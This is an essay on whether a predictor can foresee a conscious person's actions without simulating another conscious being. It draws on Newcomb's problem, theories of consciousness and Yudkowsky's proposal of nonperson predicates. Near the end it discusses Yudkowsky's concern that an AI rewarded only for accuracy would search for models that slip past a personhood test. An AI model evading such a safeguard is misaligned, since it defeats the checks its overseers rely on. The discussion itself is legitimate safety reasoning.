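# Can a Conscious Being Be Predicted Accurately Without Creating Another One?

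## The claim and what would make it true

Predicting what a person will do requires a model of that person. The model may be a handful of remembered habits, a statistical summary or, in principle, a computer simulation of the person's brain. Several writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have argued that a detailed enough model would be conscious, so running it to predict someone's behaviour would create a second conscious being. If they are right, how accurately can a predictor foresee what a person will do without creating another conscious being? The question arises in work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor foresees whether a person will take one box or two, and in work on AI safety, where researchers worry that a machine trying to understand people might build conscious models of them.

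If a friend eats at the same café every Tuesday and has ordered the lentil soup on nine of the last ten visits, anyone who knows this can predict "soup" and expect to be right about nine times in ten. A prediction read off a written tally would be just as accurate. The statistician Radford Neal remarks in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that everyone predicts other people's actions daily, and often successfully.

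Now suppose someone asks the friend, "What is it like to be you?" The tally is useless here, because the friend will pause, go through some memories, try a phrase, drop it, and give an answer they may never have given before. A predictor could easily guess that the answer will begin with a laugh. To get the wording right, it has to find out what the friend makes of their own inner life. One way to do that is to run through the same thoughts. It is much less clear whether every other way amounts to running through those thoughts too.

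In this report, the target is the conscious being whose actions are being predicted, and the predictor is the person, program or machine that predicts them. To instantiate a conscious being is to run a process that is itself conscious, whether or not it is the same individual as the target. A predictor is non-conscious if making the prediction adds no conscious being to the world. Someone who guesses that a friend will order soup at lunch counts as a non-conscious predictor in this sense, even though that person is conscious, because the guess doesn't create a new mind.

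The answer matters because of moral status. *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* uses a definition from the philosophers Jaworska and Tannenbaum, under which an entity has moral status if it counts morally, at least a little, for its own sake. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI that models an unhappy man called Fred. The AI may run thousands or millions of hypotheses about Fred and discard each one as new evidence comes in. If the hypotheses are conscious, some of them may suffer, and erasing one amounts to killing somebody, even if that person is not Fred.

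### Functionalism, simulation and self-models

Whether a model can be conscious depends on one's theory of consciousness. Functionalism is the view that a process is conscious because of what it does, whatever material it runs on. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. A state of a silicon chip that played the same role would be pain too. A simulation predicts what its target does by computing the target's successive inner states, and a detailed one reproduces the roles those states play. Neal (2026), who assumes functionalism, therefore concludes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a detailed simulation of a person is a conscious being.

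Functionalism does not imply that a predictor is conscious if it reaches the same answers as a conscious being by a different process. On this view, consciousness depends on a system's internal organisation, and two systems can behave alike but be organised differently. If every sufficiently accurate predictor had to share its target's organisation, a functionalist could conclude that predicting a conscious being accurately enough creates another one, but it is disputed whether accurate prediction requires that shared organisation.

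Other theories make the question easier to answer. The psychologist Blackmore (2025) proposes that all the models a bat, person or machine constructs are conscious. If so, a predictor creates consciousness as soon as it has a model, however poor. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, not on the program it runs, which suggests that an ordinary computer could predict a conscious being without creating another. Accuracy matters more on views between these, where some models are conscious and others are not.

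A self-model is a mind's working representation of itself, including what it takes its experiences to be. The friend's answer over lunch comes from a self-model.

### Four claims that travel together

Somebody who holds that "past a certain accuracy, nobody can predict people without creating them" has made at least four claims:

- A limit exists. Some accuracy is out of reach for every non-conscious predictor, though not for every predictor.
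- The limit lies at a certain accuracy, which one could in principle write down as a figure.
- The limit is abrupt. Just below it a predictor needs no consciousness, and just above it a predictor cannot do without.
- The limit exists because of self-models. Past that point a predictor has to reproduce the target's picture of itself.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A limit could exist for reasons unrelated to self-models. For example, a non-conscious predictor might fail because too many memories could come to the target's mind. A limit could also exist for everyone but differ between people, or from day to day for the same person. Self-models could matter a great deal without producing a limit, if a predictor could work out what a self-model will lead someone to say without going through the experiences it describes. The threshold argument has to rule out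 this last possibility, because it holds that prediction beyond some accuracy forces a predictor to reproduce the target's self-model and hence its consciousness.

### Stating the limit exactly

Accuracy is the share of a target's actions that a predictor gets right in a given set of situations and over a given horizon. The horizon is how far ahead, or over how many successive actions, the prediction runs. Let a(r) be the best accuracy that any non-conscious predictor can reach with resources r, mainly memory and computing time. As r grows, a(r) rises or stays level, because a predictor can leave extra resources unused.

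The accuracy a(r) cannot exceed the noise ceiling, c, which is the best accuracy any predictor, conscious or not, could reach given chance events and what instruments can measure about the target. A hard limit means that a(r) stays below c by some fixed margin however large r grows. If a(r) approached c without reaching it, there would be no hard limit, because enough computing would achieve any accuracy below c. A resource-bound limit is the weaker claim that a(r) falls short of c for all the resources that physics allows. Every hard limit is also a resource-bound limit, but a resource-bound limit is not hard if some non-conscious method would work but needs more memory than the universe could hold.

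Let b(r) be the best accuracy that any predictor can reach with resources r. If a(r) and b(r) are equal and both are below c, the computer is too small, so the shortfall isn't proof of anything about consciousness. Consciousness is relevant only if b(r) is higher than a(r).

The best a predictor can do in any situation is name the most likely action, so the ceiling on accuracy, c, is the average probability of the most likely action across all situations. Someone who takes tea seven times in ten, for reasons that no measurement reveals, has a ceiling of 70% on that choice. If a target decides by a fair quantum coin flip, the ceiling is 50%, and failing to exceed it is not evidence of a limit specific to non-conscious predictors.

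How much a measurement could reveal is open to argument. The computer scientist Aaronson sets a generous standard in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He calls a system predictable, roughly, if some physically possible technology, even one nobody has built, would let an outside observer learn enough about the system, without destroying it, to calculate reliable probabilities for what it will do. A predictor that has only records of past behaviour can achieve less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a paper on AI systems, starts from the result that observations of undisturbed behaviour can put bounds on what happens once somebody intervenes in the environment, but cannot determine it. For example, a record of the friend ordering soup on ten Tuesdays does not establish what the friend will order when the café takes soup off the menu.

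Predicting further ahead can also lower the best achievable accuracy. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a ball bouncing among disks, where each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's path by five. After twelve collisions, an initial uncertainty the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 centimetres, enough for the ball to miss a disk it might have hit in the centre.

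Neal considers it an open empirical question whether thought depends only on coarse features of the brain that an instrument could measure without disturbing it. He guesses that some people's decisions depend on finer details. If so, a predictor could create a conscious simulation that closely resembles such a person but still has a significant chance of choosing differently, which would make the prediction wrong.

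A target who hears a prediction may do the opposite out of spite, which philosophers call the paradox of predictability. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while also acting to disprove the prediction. The difficulty is the same for conscious and non-conscious predictors, so the definitions above assume that the predictor keeps its forecast to itself.

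### Why a single percentage means little

Suppose 950 of a target's 1,000 actions are habits and the other 50 are choices between two options that depend on reflection. A model that knows all the habits and tosses a coin for the rest would get about 975 right, or 97.5%, without modelling any reflection. Only the last 2.5 percentage points depend on predicting the reflective choices better than chance. A model that knows all the habits would have to get 40 of those 50 choices right to reach 99%, and 49 to reach 99.9%.

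The 97.5% also depends as much on the list of actions as on the target. If 500 of the 1,000 actions depended on reflection, the same method would score 75%. If the 50 hard cases were open questions, like the one over lunch, flipping a coin would not help and the score would drop to about 95%. Anyone who sets the limit at a particular accuracy therefore has to specify the actions, and would do better to state the accuracy on the hard ones alone.

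Neal includes a related precaution in his definition for a single two-way choice. He requires R, the probability that the prediction is correct, to be the same for people who take one option as for people who take the other. Otherwise, if nine in ten people took both boxes, a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting both, while being wrong about everyone who took only one.

The horizon matters as much as the list. If a predictor is right about each action 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 actions in a row right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time on each action. These figures change if the errors aren't independent. If they all fall together, on the rare days when the target is ill, the chance of getting all 100 right could be as high as 99%.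 It drops to zero if exactly one error occurs in every hundred actions. A conversation is even harder to predict, because one wrong reply can change everything that follows.

### What "abrupt" adds

A limit could be hard without being abrupt. Suppose m(x) is the smallest amount of consciousness that a predictor with accuracy of at least x can contain. Below the limit, m(x) is zero. If the limit is gradual, m(x) rises slowly from zero, and a predictor slightly above the limit may contain only something faint or fragmentary, whereas m(x) jumps at an abrupt limit. If consciousness turned out to have no borderline cases, m(x) could not rise gradually from zero, so any limit would be abrupt.

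The 1,000 actions allow a weaker kind of abruptness, which is easy to confuse with the jump in m(x). Suppose that only a conscious simulation can predict the 50 reflective decisions better than a coin flip. A predictor that simulates one of them correctly raises its expected score from 97.5% to 97.55%, and creates a conscious being for as long as that decision takes. As it simulates more decisions, its score and the total amount of experience it creates rise gradually. Anyone who defends an abrupt limit should say whether the claim is about how conscious the simulated being is or about how much simulating the predictor does.

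A builder who knew where an abrupt limit lay could stop just short of it without creating another conscious being. If the limit were gradual, each gain in accuracy beyond the point where it began might create a little more of whatever makes consciousness matter morally, and somebody would have to decide how much was too much.

### How far the published arguments go

In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky thinks it "likely (though not certain)" that a powerful enough mind trying to model a human as accurately as possible will create a model that is itself a person, unless it has some safeguard against doing so. He gives no probability. Even if he is right about the most accurate model, a non-conscious model might be almost as accurate.

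Neal finds it necessary to simulate a person's thoughts in detail to reach an accuracy of, say, R = 0.9999. He uses the figure as an example of very high accuracy and doesn't suggest that it marks a threshold. His reason, which has little to do with self-models, is that some people's thoughts vary so much that a stray memory, or a pencil lead breaking in the middle of a calculation, could change the person's choice.

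Aaronson argues that a person could base a choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd or even number of letters. He infers that a reliable predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. That seems right if the predictor has to handle anything the person might do. But people rarely choose this way, and a predictor that only has to be right about what they actually do may need much less than a copy.

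The closest thing to a hard limit comes from a note on Newcomb's problem on the website of Constructor Theory, a research programme in theoretical physics. According to the note, nobody can know a piece of knowledge before someone creates it, so the only way to predict a creative choice is to simulate the person who makes it. If so, a bigger computer would not remove the need for a simulation. But the argument depends on the choice being creative, and it does not show that a simulation of that particular person has to produce the knowledge, since two mathematicians can arrive at the same proof by different routes.

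None of these arguments establishes an abrupt limit. That the limit is both hard and abrupt is a conjecture that goes beyond the published arguments, even without the further claim that self-models cause it. For the full claim to be true, some actions must be impossible to predict correctly without reproducing the target's self-model, however much memory and time the predictor uses. Reproducing the self-model must also be enough for consciousness, and no half-conscious version can be able to predict those actions. Refuting the hard limit would require only one non-conscious predictor that reaches the ceiling, even if it were far too large for anyone to build.

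## An AI that models the people around it

Suppose the friend from the café has a household AI that orders food, books appointments and gives reminders about painkillers for a bad knee. The AI does all this better if it can predict the friend. Its designers have only set it to find whatever model best fits what it sees and hears, and nobody has asked it to create a conscious being.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that an AI set to model the world around it may form models of people that are themselves people. The AI has to explain what people do and want, and why they talk about "the mystery of subjective experience". The model that predicts all this most precisely may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If someone asked a good model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would answer that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same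 reason that he would. He calls this outcome likely but not certain.

Yudkowsky compares the search for such a model to the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' paths with epicycles, circles whose centres travel round larger circles, which bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Later astronomers used the law of gravity to calculate, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus and its neighbours would be. Their predictions were so accurate that the small remaining errors in Uranus's predicted position led astronomers to Neptune. He thinks the best predictions came from a model that resembled the solar system point by point, and he expects the same to hold for people.

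The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Enough epicycles can trace any smooth closed path as closely as one likes, so astronomers didn't need a theory of gravity to predict a repeating orbit accurately. But epicycles could not have revealed an unseen planet. An AI that predicts only the friend's routine is like an astronomer using epicycles, and it may not need a model that resembles the friend until circumstances change.

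A simulated Uranus also has no mass and pulls on nothing. Arbital's example is an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the aeroplane's shape, mass and engine power. An engineer's model has to calculate the flow of air over the wings, but even that model doesn't fly. However, addition done inside a simulation is still addition. Whether a detailed simulation of the friend would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like mass or more like addition, which astronomical examples can't settle.

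### The threshold argument in steps

Yudkowsky writes about detail in general. The threshold argument is more specific, because it depends on the target's self-model:

1. Some of a person's actions depend on the details of their self-model. The clearest examples are answers to questions about what an experience is like.
2. To predict those actions beyond a certain accuracy, a predictor needs a part that does the self-model's work. That part has to take in what is happening to the person and produce what the person will think and say about it.
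3. Anything that does the self-model's work is conscious.
4. So no predictor can pass that accuracy without containing something conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Where self-reports come from

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two problems. The hard problem is why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. The meta-problem is why people think there is a hard problem, and so why they say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Such statements are behaviour, so scientists can look for the mechanism behind them as they would for any other behaviour. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) makes the same point, that a solution to the meta-problem has to explain only what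 people say and do.

Chalmers wants an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness. If one exists, somebody could in principle write a program that produced the friend's self-reports without referring to experience in its code. The program might still be conscious when it ran. As Chalmers notes, a computational explanation of human behaviour need not mention neurons, even though neurons cause that behaviour.

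He expects self-reports to come from an internal model, because any intelligent system needs to represent its own states. If it judges that it is in danger, for instance, it helps to represent that it has made this judgement. This supports the premise that self-reports depend on a self-model. But a self-model alone does not make people find their minds mysterious. People represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and these rarely puzzle them the way pain does.

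Chalmers explains the difference by borrowing an idea about colour. The visual system has little information about the physics of surfaces, so it tracks similarities and differences by treating objects as if they had simple qualities, such as redness. Introspection may track mental states in a similar way. It may also represent the complicated process of seeing a red square as a simple relation, awareness, between a person and a colour. People would then report something simple that resists explanation, because their self-model represents it that way.

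The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a related theory, in which awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Chalmers objects that people also seem to be aware of things they are not attending to. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger focuses more on the self. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) lists four components of his theory: a sense of initiative, a sense of ownership, a space organised around oneself, and the experience of being someone. The system takes its model of itself for reality, and *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) calls such models transparent. To a system with a transparent self-model, its own experience seems as undeniable as trees and cars.

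If the self-model is a simplified sketch, as Graziano's theory implies, the friend's reports may depend mostly on the sketch and much less on the rest of the brain. A predictor could then get the reports right by copying the sketch, which should take far less computing than simulating a brain. This would avoid creating a conscious being only if the sketch isn't what makes the friend conscious. If it is, the copy would be conscious too, and prediction would start to create conscious beings at a much lower accuracy than one would guess from thinking about brain simulations.

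### How far stock answers go

Many self-reports are easy to predict from general patterns. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56% accepted physicalism about the mind and 27% accepted non-physicalism, so a predictor that always guessed "physicalism" would have been right about most of them. It could do much better by reading what each of them had published. Anyone who has read Chalmers's paper can predict, without a detailed model of his inner life, that he will reject illusionism (the view that consciousness is a kind of introspective illusion) on the grounds that people obviously feel pain.

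Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a small program that produces reports of this kind. It uses a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from stated assumptions, and some of its reports are structured like human ones. Chalmers comments that most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious. He thinks that if more sophisticated programs turn out the same way, researchers should be cautious about treating a machine's puzzlement over consciousness as a sign that it is conscious. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) more optimistically proposes a test based on verbal reports, in an ideal scenario. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes language models producing such reports.

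The Muehlhauser–Shlegeris program is evidence that a very simple program can produce general talk about consciousness. It did not have to match what a particular person would say, which is much harder when the question is new. Suppose the household AI has to predict whether the friend will say the knee pain was more like the burn from the stove or the ache after the flu. With 100 remembered experiences, there are 485,100 questions about which of two experiences is more like a third, and the friend has answered almost none of them.

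The AI might still do well. It could use 500 numbers to give each experience a position in a space with five dimensions, adjust the positions to fit the answers it has heard, and always pick the nearer of the two. If the friend's comparisons follow such a pattern, those numbers could predict nearly all of them, and few people would think a list of 500 numbers was conscious.

Yet in Chalmers's colour analogy, introspection keeps track of similarities between mental states, so the list performs part of the self-model's function. If the whole function is this simple, something non-conscious can perform it, and the third premise is false. The self-model may do much more, such as bringing up memories or making the friend want to change the subject. Performing the whole function would then more plausibly require consciousness, but a predictor may not need to perform all of it to get the answer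 right.

### Describing a self-model and running one

A doctor who writes "patient thinks the pain is getting worse" has described part of the patient's self-model. The note is enough to predict the patient's answer to "Is it getting worse?", and writing it creates no pain. To run a self-model, a predictor has to compute how the model changes from moment to moment and what it leads the person to say. Between describing a self-model and running it, a predictor can reason about it from outside. For example, the household AI might work out, without computing any annoyance, that the friend likes to think of themselves as patient, has been waiting for forty minutes, and will therefore deny being annoyed.

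Reasoning from outside may stop working when an answer depends on many things at once. The AI's uncertainty might still prevent it from creating anyone. Since it can't know the friend's exact state, its model will average over many possibilities, and perhaps an average is too abstract to be conscious, even if it gives good probabilities for what the friend will say about consciousness. Yudkowsky replies that this would be convenient, but asks how anyone could know it. Labeling part of a model "abstract" doesn't remove it from the computation, and the interacting parts may still form a sentient system.

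He is right that the label makes no difference, but the way the AI calculates the average might. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no facts about the friend's morning that the AI doesn't know, such as whether they slept badly. It could run a separate simulation for each of the 1,048,576 combinations and average the answers. If such a simulation is conscious, this method creates more than a million conscious beings. The AI could instead store a probability for each fact and add up how far each one is likely to shift the answer. That calculation would not include any definite version of the friend.

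Adding up separate effects works well only if the effects don't interact. A friend who is tired or has just had bad news may still enjoy a joke, but a friend who is tired and has just had bad news may burst into tears. When effects interact like this, the program has to work through many of the combinations, find another shortcut or accept less accuracy. Reflective answers probably depend on combinations more than habits do, so averaging is least likely to help with the actions that matter most to the threshold argument.

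### What capability forces

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves theorems about what an agent must keep track of to do well at a range of tasks. These theorems bear on whether accurate prediction requires something like a self-model. The agent bets on what will happen after a given series of actions, and its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible one.

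If an event has a 90% chance of happening, the best bet succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so its regret is 0.8w/0.9, or about 0.89w. To keep its regret on such bets to 5%, it can bet wrongly at most about 5.6% of the time. In general, regret equals w × 4m/(1 + 2m), where m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. Low regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes, except on bets close to a coin flip.

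Nayebi derives a result about memory from this. Suppose the friend says "I'm fine" on two mornings, once after a good night's sleep, when they have a 90% chance of accepting an invitation, and once after a quarrel, when the chance is 10%. If the AI's memory is in the same state on both mornings, it has to bet the same way both times, and its regret averages 0.44 whatever it does. An AI with low regret on such pairs must have a memory that tells the two mornings apart. The theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random, and it requires them to do well only on average.

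An AI that predicts the friend's self-reports well must therefore distinguish between states of the friend that lead to confidently different answers. This supports the premise that prediction needs something that does the self-model's work, but only in the sense that the AI must make these distinctions. The theorem doesn't specify how it makes them. In Nayebi's proof, the memory can be any function of what the agent has observed, so a file with the entries "slept well" and "quarrelled" would do. The requirement also covers only distinctions that the tasks test. Perfect bets at even odds, for example, don't show that an agent has the right probabilities, because it would bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. Recovering the probabilities requires bets at many different odds.

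The paper makes no claims about consciousness. Nayebi goes further in an essay with the same title, *What Capable Agents Must Know*. A diagram in the essay has one arrow from capability to world models, memory and variables that resemble emotions because they track the agent's situation across many tasks, and a second arrow from these structures to subjective experience. Nayebi has proved results for the first arrow, and writes that the second "has not been proven", though he finds it reasonable. Part of his case is that an agent cannot predict the results of its actions without a model of itself. A commenter suggested building an intelligent system and then blocking its ability to think about its own cognition. Nayebi answered that such a system would be much worse at planning.

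A model of one's own actions can leave out experience. To predict that turning on a tap will fill a glass, a robot needs a model of its hand, but not of what anything feels like. The essay is also about the AI's self-model, whereas the threshold argument is about the friend's. If Nayebi is right, a capable enough AI is conscious whether it predicts people or the weather. An AI that was already conscious for this reason could still predict the friend without creating another conscious being.

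### Would doing the self-model's work be enough?

The premise that anything doing the self-model's work is conscious has to be supported by a theory of consciousness, most obviously functionalism. Functionalists judge consciousness by internal organisation, so they don't generally regard a giant table of prepared responses, like the one in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, as conscious. Anyone making the argument therefore has to use "work" in the same sense throughout. If it means producing the right answers, any accurate predictor of self-reports does the work, conscious or not. If it means going through the right internal process, they have to show that no other process predicts as well.

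Even a predictor that went through the right process might not be conscious. Chalmers sets out six views of how consciousness relates to the processes that produce people's reports about it, and these views have different consequences for a predictor that runs a self-model.

| View | How consciousness relates to the reports | Is running the self-model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order state | Consciousness is the self-model's activity of attributing special states to oneself | Yes |
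| Lower-order state | Consciousness is the perception or attention that the self-model describes | Only if the predictor runs those states too |
| Correlation | Consciousness accompanies these processes but doesn't cause anything in them | It depends on which natural laws link the two |
| Realisation | Consciousness does the causal work in these processes | No, if something else could do the same work |
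| Strong illusionism | Nobody has experiences, though people judge that they do | No, and the target isn't conscious either |
| No solution | No explanation of the reports can leave consciousness out | Unclear, because a program might not reproduce the reports at all |

Only the higher-order view supports the premise as it stands, and Chalmers thinks that view confuses two levels, since consciousness seems to be what the self-model describes. A defender of the threshold argument could switch to the lower-order view, but would then need a separate argument that an accurate predictor must also reproduce the perception and attention that the self-model describes. Chalmers finds realisation the most promising view for people who think consciousness is something beyond physical processes, and strong illusionism the best option for people who don't.

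The view that there is no solution could also lead to a hard limit, for a different reason. If consciousness affected what people say in ways that no other description could capture, a non-conscious predictor might always miss something. But Chalmers thinks it is far from clear how this would work. And if the effects were completely unpredictable, conscious predictors would miss them too.

Integrated information theory contradicts the premise. Chalmers explains that it implies every highly conscious system has a simulated counterpart that performs the same computation and makes the same reports but has no integrated information, and so no consciousness. He treats this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt the theory, because whatever makes people conscious ought to be central to explaining why they say they are. If he is right about that, a predictor that copied the mechanism behind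 human reports would probably also copy the basis of consciousness. A different mechanism might still predict the reports.

Even if the household AI predicted every word the friend said about their inner life, observers who disagreed about consciousness would still disagree about whether the AI contained a second conscious being. Frankish (2019) argues in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* that once somebody has explained why people believe they are conscious, nothing remains to explain. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions on consciousness can account for what people say about their inner lives, and that nobody can tell which account is correct without assuming one of the positions.

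Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that the limit is abrupt. In his report on consciousness for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser assumes that functionalism is true and that consciousness, like life, has a fuzzy boundary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the line between people and non-people looks sharp today partly because so few things exist in between. An AI that tried millions of models of the friend, each slightly more detailed than the last, could create many of these intermediate cases.

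### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard that he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a program and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Its designer therefore needs to know only enough about consciousness to recognise some things that lack it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, gives the example of a test that clears only rocks, which would be safe but useless. A useful test must clear enough programs, including good models of people, to make a capable AI possible. Yudkowsky had no such test in 2008.

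A sound test could also put a lower bound on the limit. If it showed that a model was not conscious, and that model got 95% of the friend's reflective answers right, any limit for those answers would have to be at 95% or above. The test could not locate the limit, because a "don't know" result for a better model would not mean that model was conscious.

It can be hard to tell whether a general-purpose program contains a person. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates gravity. A huge enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person, so nobody can declare all gravity simulations safe in advance. Searching for accuracy makes the problem worse. If the designers ban every model that has a component labelled "self", the most accurate model left may do the same calculations under another name.

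The test might also create a conscious being. If the designers run a program to find out whether it is conscious, and it is, the conscious being already exists. Studying the code without running it seems safer, but a sufficiently elaborate analysis might run a person as one of its steps. The designers could not use the test to check its own safety beforehand, because that would require running it. Giving the problem to an AI raises the same difficulty because, as Yudkowsky replied to a commenter who suggested it, the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

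The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this circle is easier to escape. He argued about it with Yudkowsky in a discussion of mindcrime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm that a machine does through its own computations. Christiano imagined the first AI that could predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer if asked whether a computation described to him might be mindcrime. The AI could be cautious, avoiding doubtful cases or asking people about them. Christiano saw no reason why predicting these answers should require conscious models when similar questions do not. He argued that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough for the AI to predict that Yudkowsky would object to a full simulation of himself.

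Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could learn from a large collection of his remarks how to apply them to computer programs. He also worried that if a definition of personhood missed only a few cases, an AI looking for the most accurate model of a human outside the definition would be unusually likely to find one of them. Christiano answered that the AI should itself be motivated to avoid thinking in ways that people would object to, so that it would not search for a way around the rule.

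Christiano's plan needs only rough predictions, because a cautious test still works if it raises many false alarms. The plan looks workable for an AI that has no incentive to get past the test, but Yudkowsky's worry is more convincing for an AI whose training rewards only accuracy.

### Simulated societies and imagined people

The novelist Iain M. Banks makes the same claim about whole societies in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Advanced civilisations in the novel simulate the future before important decisions. Algorithms that stand in for things like public opinion are usually enough, but sometimes the civilisations get useful answers only by modelling individuals in such depth that the simulated people are alive. Switching off the simulation would then be genocide, a dilemma Banks calls the Simming Problem. *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) summarises it by saying that the more accurate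 the simulated people are, the harder they are to distinguish morally from real ones. A novel can't show that such cases would arise, and groups are often easier to predict than their members. If 10,000 people each have an independent 60% chance of voting yes, the result will be within one percentage point of 60% about 19 times out of 20. A predictor can know this even if it can predict each voter correctly only 60% of the time.

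A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks whether novelists, who are advised to be cruel to their characters, are already mistreating people. The commenter thinks it is probably all right, because the characters in authors' heads aren't very detailed. There is also no real person to check an invented character against, so accuracy doesn't apply. It does apply when people imagine a friend, and those who know the friend well can often guess how they would answer a question about their feelings. People probably do this partly by asking how they would feel in the friend's place, using their own self-model with a few changes. Any resulting feeling seems to belong to the person imagining the friend, so there is no second conscious being unless one brain can contain two at once. A machine with no experiences of its own has no such self-model to adapt, so it would have to build one or predict the friend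 in some other way.

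## A predictor that must foresee one choice

The household AI must predict thousands of actions, and its accuracy depends on which ones are counted. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, the predictor must foresee only one choice between two options, so its accuracy is easier to state.

Suppose the friend from the café enters a building where a predictor examines them and then prepares two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expects the friend to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expects the friend to take both. Nobody can change the contents after that. The friend then goes into another room, thinks for as long as they like, and takes either the closed box or both boxes. They know the rules and that the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice a person makes.

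Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result, given that the person takes it. On average, people who take one box receive R × $1,000,000, and people who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If R is 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. The two amounts are equal at R = 0.5005, so the theory recommends taking one box when R is higher than that. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The friend's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, so this theory recommends taking both at any value of R.

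The theories therefore disagree as soon as the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, but Neal expects that many would take one box even at R = 0.6. This matters because ordinary statistics may be enough for moderate accuracy, even if, as Neal argues, near-perfect accuracy requires a conscious simulation.

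### Sorting people into categories

Groups of people differ in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so Neal expects them to differ in how often they take one box. A predictor can record what people in each group have done and assume that newcomers will do the same. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always names the more common choice in a person's group, it predicts 87% of people correctly, but its accuracy is 89% for those who take both boxes and only 73% for those who take one. Neal's definition of R requires these two accuracies to be equal, so the predictor has to predict one box for a random 13.9% of the larger group, which gives an R of 0.77.

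In another example, one person in ten belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside the group takes both boxes. The predictor reaches R = 0.94 by predicting one box for 94% of the group and both boxes for everyone else. It knows only whether each person belongs to the group, and 60% of its one-box predictions are wrong. Even an R above 0.9 can therefore reflect how choices are spread through a population more than how people make them.

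R is also an average, and the predictor may do worse with some people. Neal considers a case where R = 0.7 and the population is split into two groups. Each person knows the size of both groups but has no idea how either tends to choose. Someone whose group makes up 20% of the population should then estimate only a 0.63 chance that the predictor is right about them.

Neal also imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor achieves R = 0.8. The townspeople don't know what data it uses. It might be using church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant orders, none of which contain anyone's thoughts about the boxes.

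To collect its data, the predictor would have to watch people actually make the choice, since they often behave differently from how they say they would. At first it would have no record of success, so it would have to fake one. If people who believed that R was 0.7 could be predicted only with an R of 0.65, it would have to start again with a lower claim, and repeat this until the claim was true. This would be expensive and dishonest, but it would need no new technology.

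An experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), which Neal discusses, suggests that the method could work. Forty people answered several dozen questions about a related game, the prisoner's dilemma, and then faced a Newcomb problem with about a dollar at stake. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that used the earlier answers to classify 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers correctly. Neal points out that the true figures are probably lower, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same forty people they tested it on.

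Crude methods can also predict other small choices. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson recalls writing a program to guess which of two keys a person would press next. It used only patterns in the earlier presses and was regularly right about 70% of the time, so a predictor can beat chance by a wide margin without any model of what the person is thinking. Neuroscientists who used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons people would press were right about 60% of the time. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show that patterns are more informative than scans.

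A predictor can improve on this by using more attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are over a million categories, far too many to fill with observations. But if the attributes and the choice are related only in pairs, a statistical model can cover every category with 231 numbers. A functionalist has no reason to think such a model is conscious, because nothing in it performs the function of weighing up a decision.

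### Where categories run out

Neal expects accuracy to keep rising as the predictor adds attributes, and he gives no figure at which the improvement stops. He sees a difficulty when the attributes become very detailed, such as the strengths of individual connections between neurons. The friend will then differ greatly from everyone the predictor has data on, so it can't learn from its records what such a person tends to do. To use this detail, the predictor has to know how brains work and calculate what the friend's will do next.

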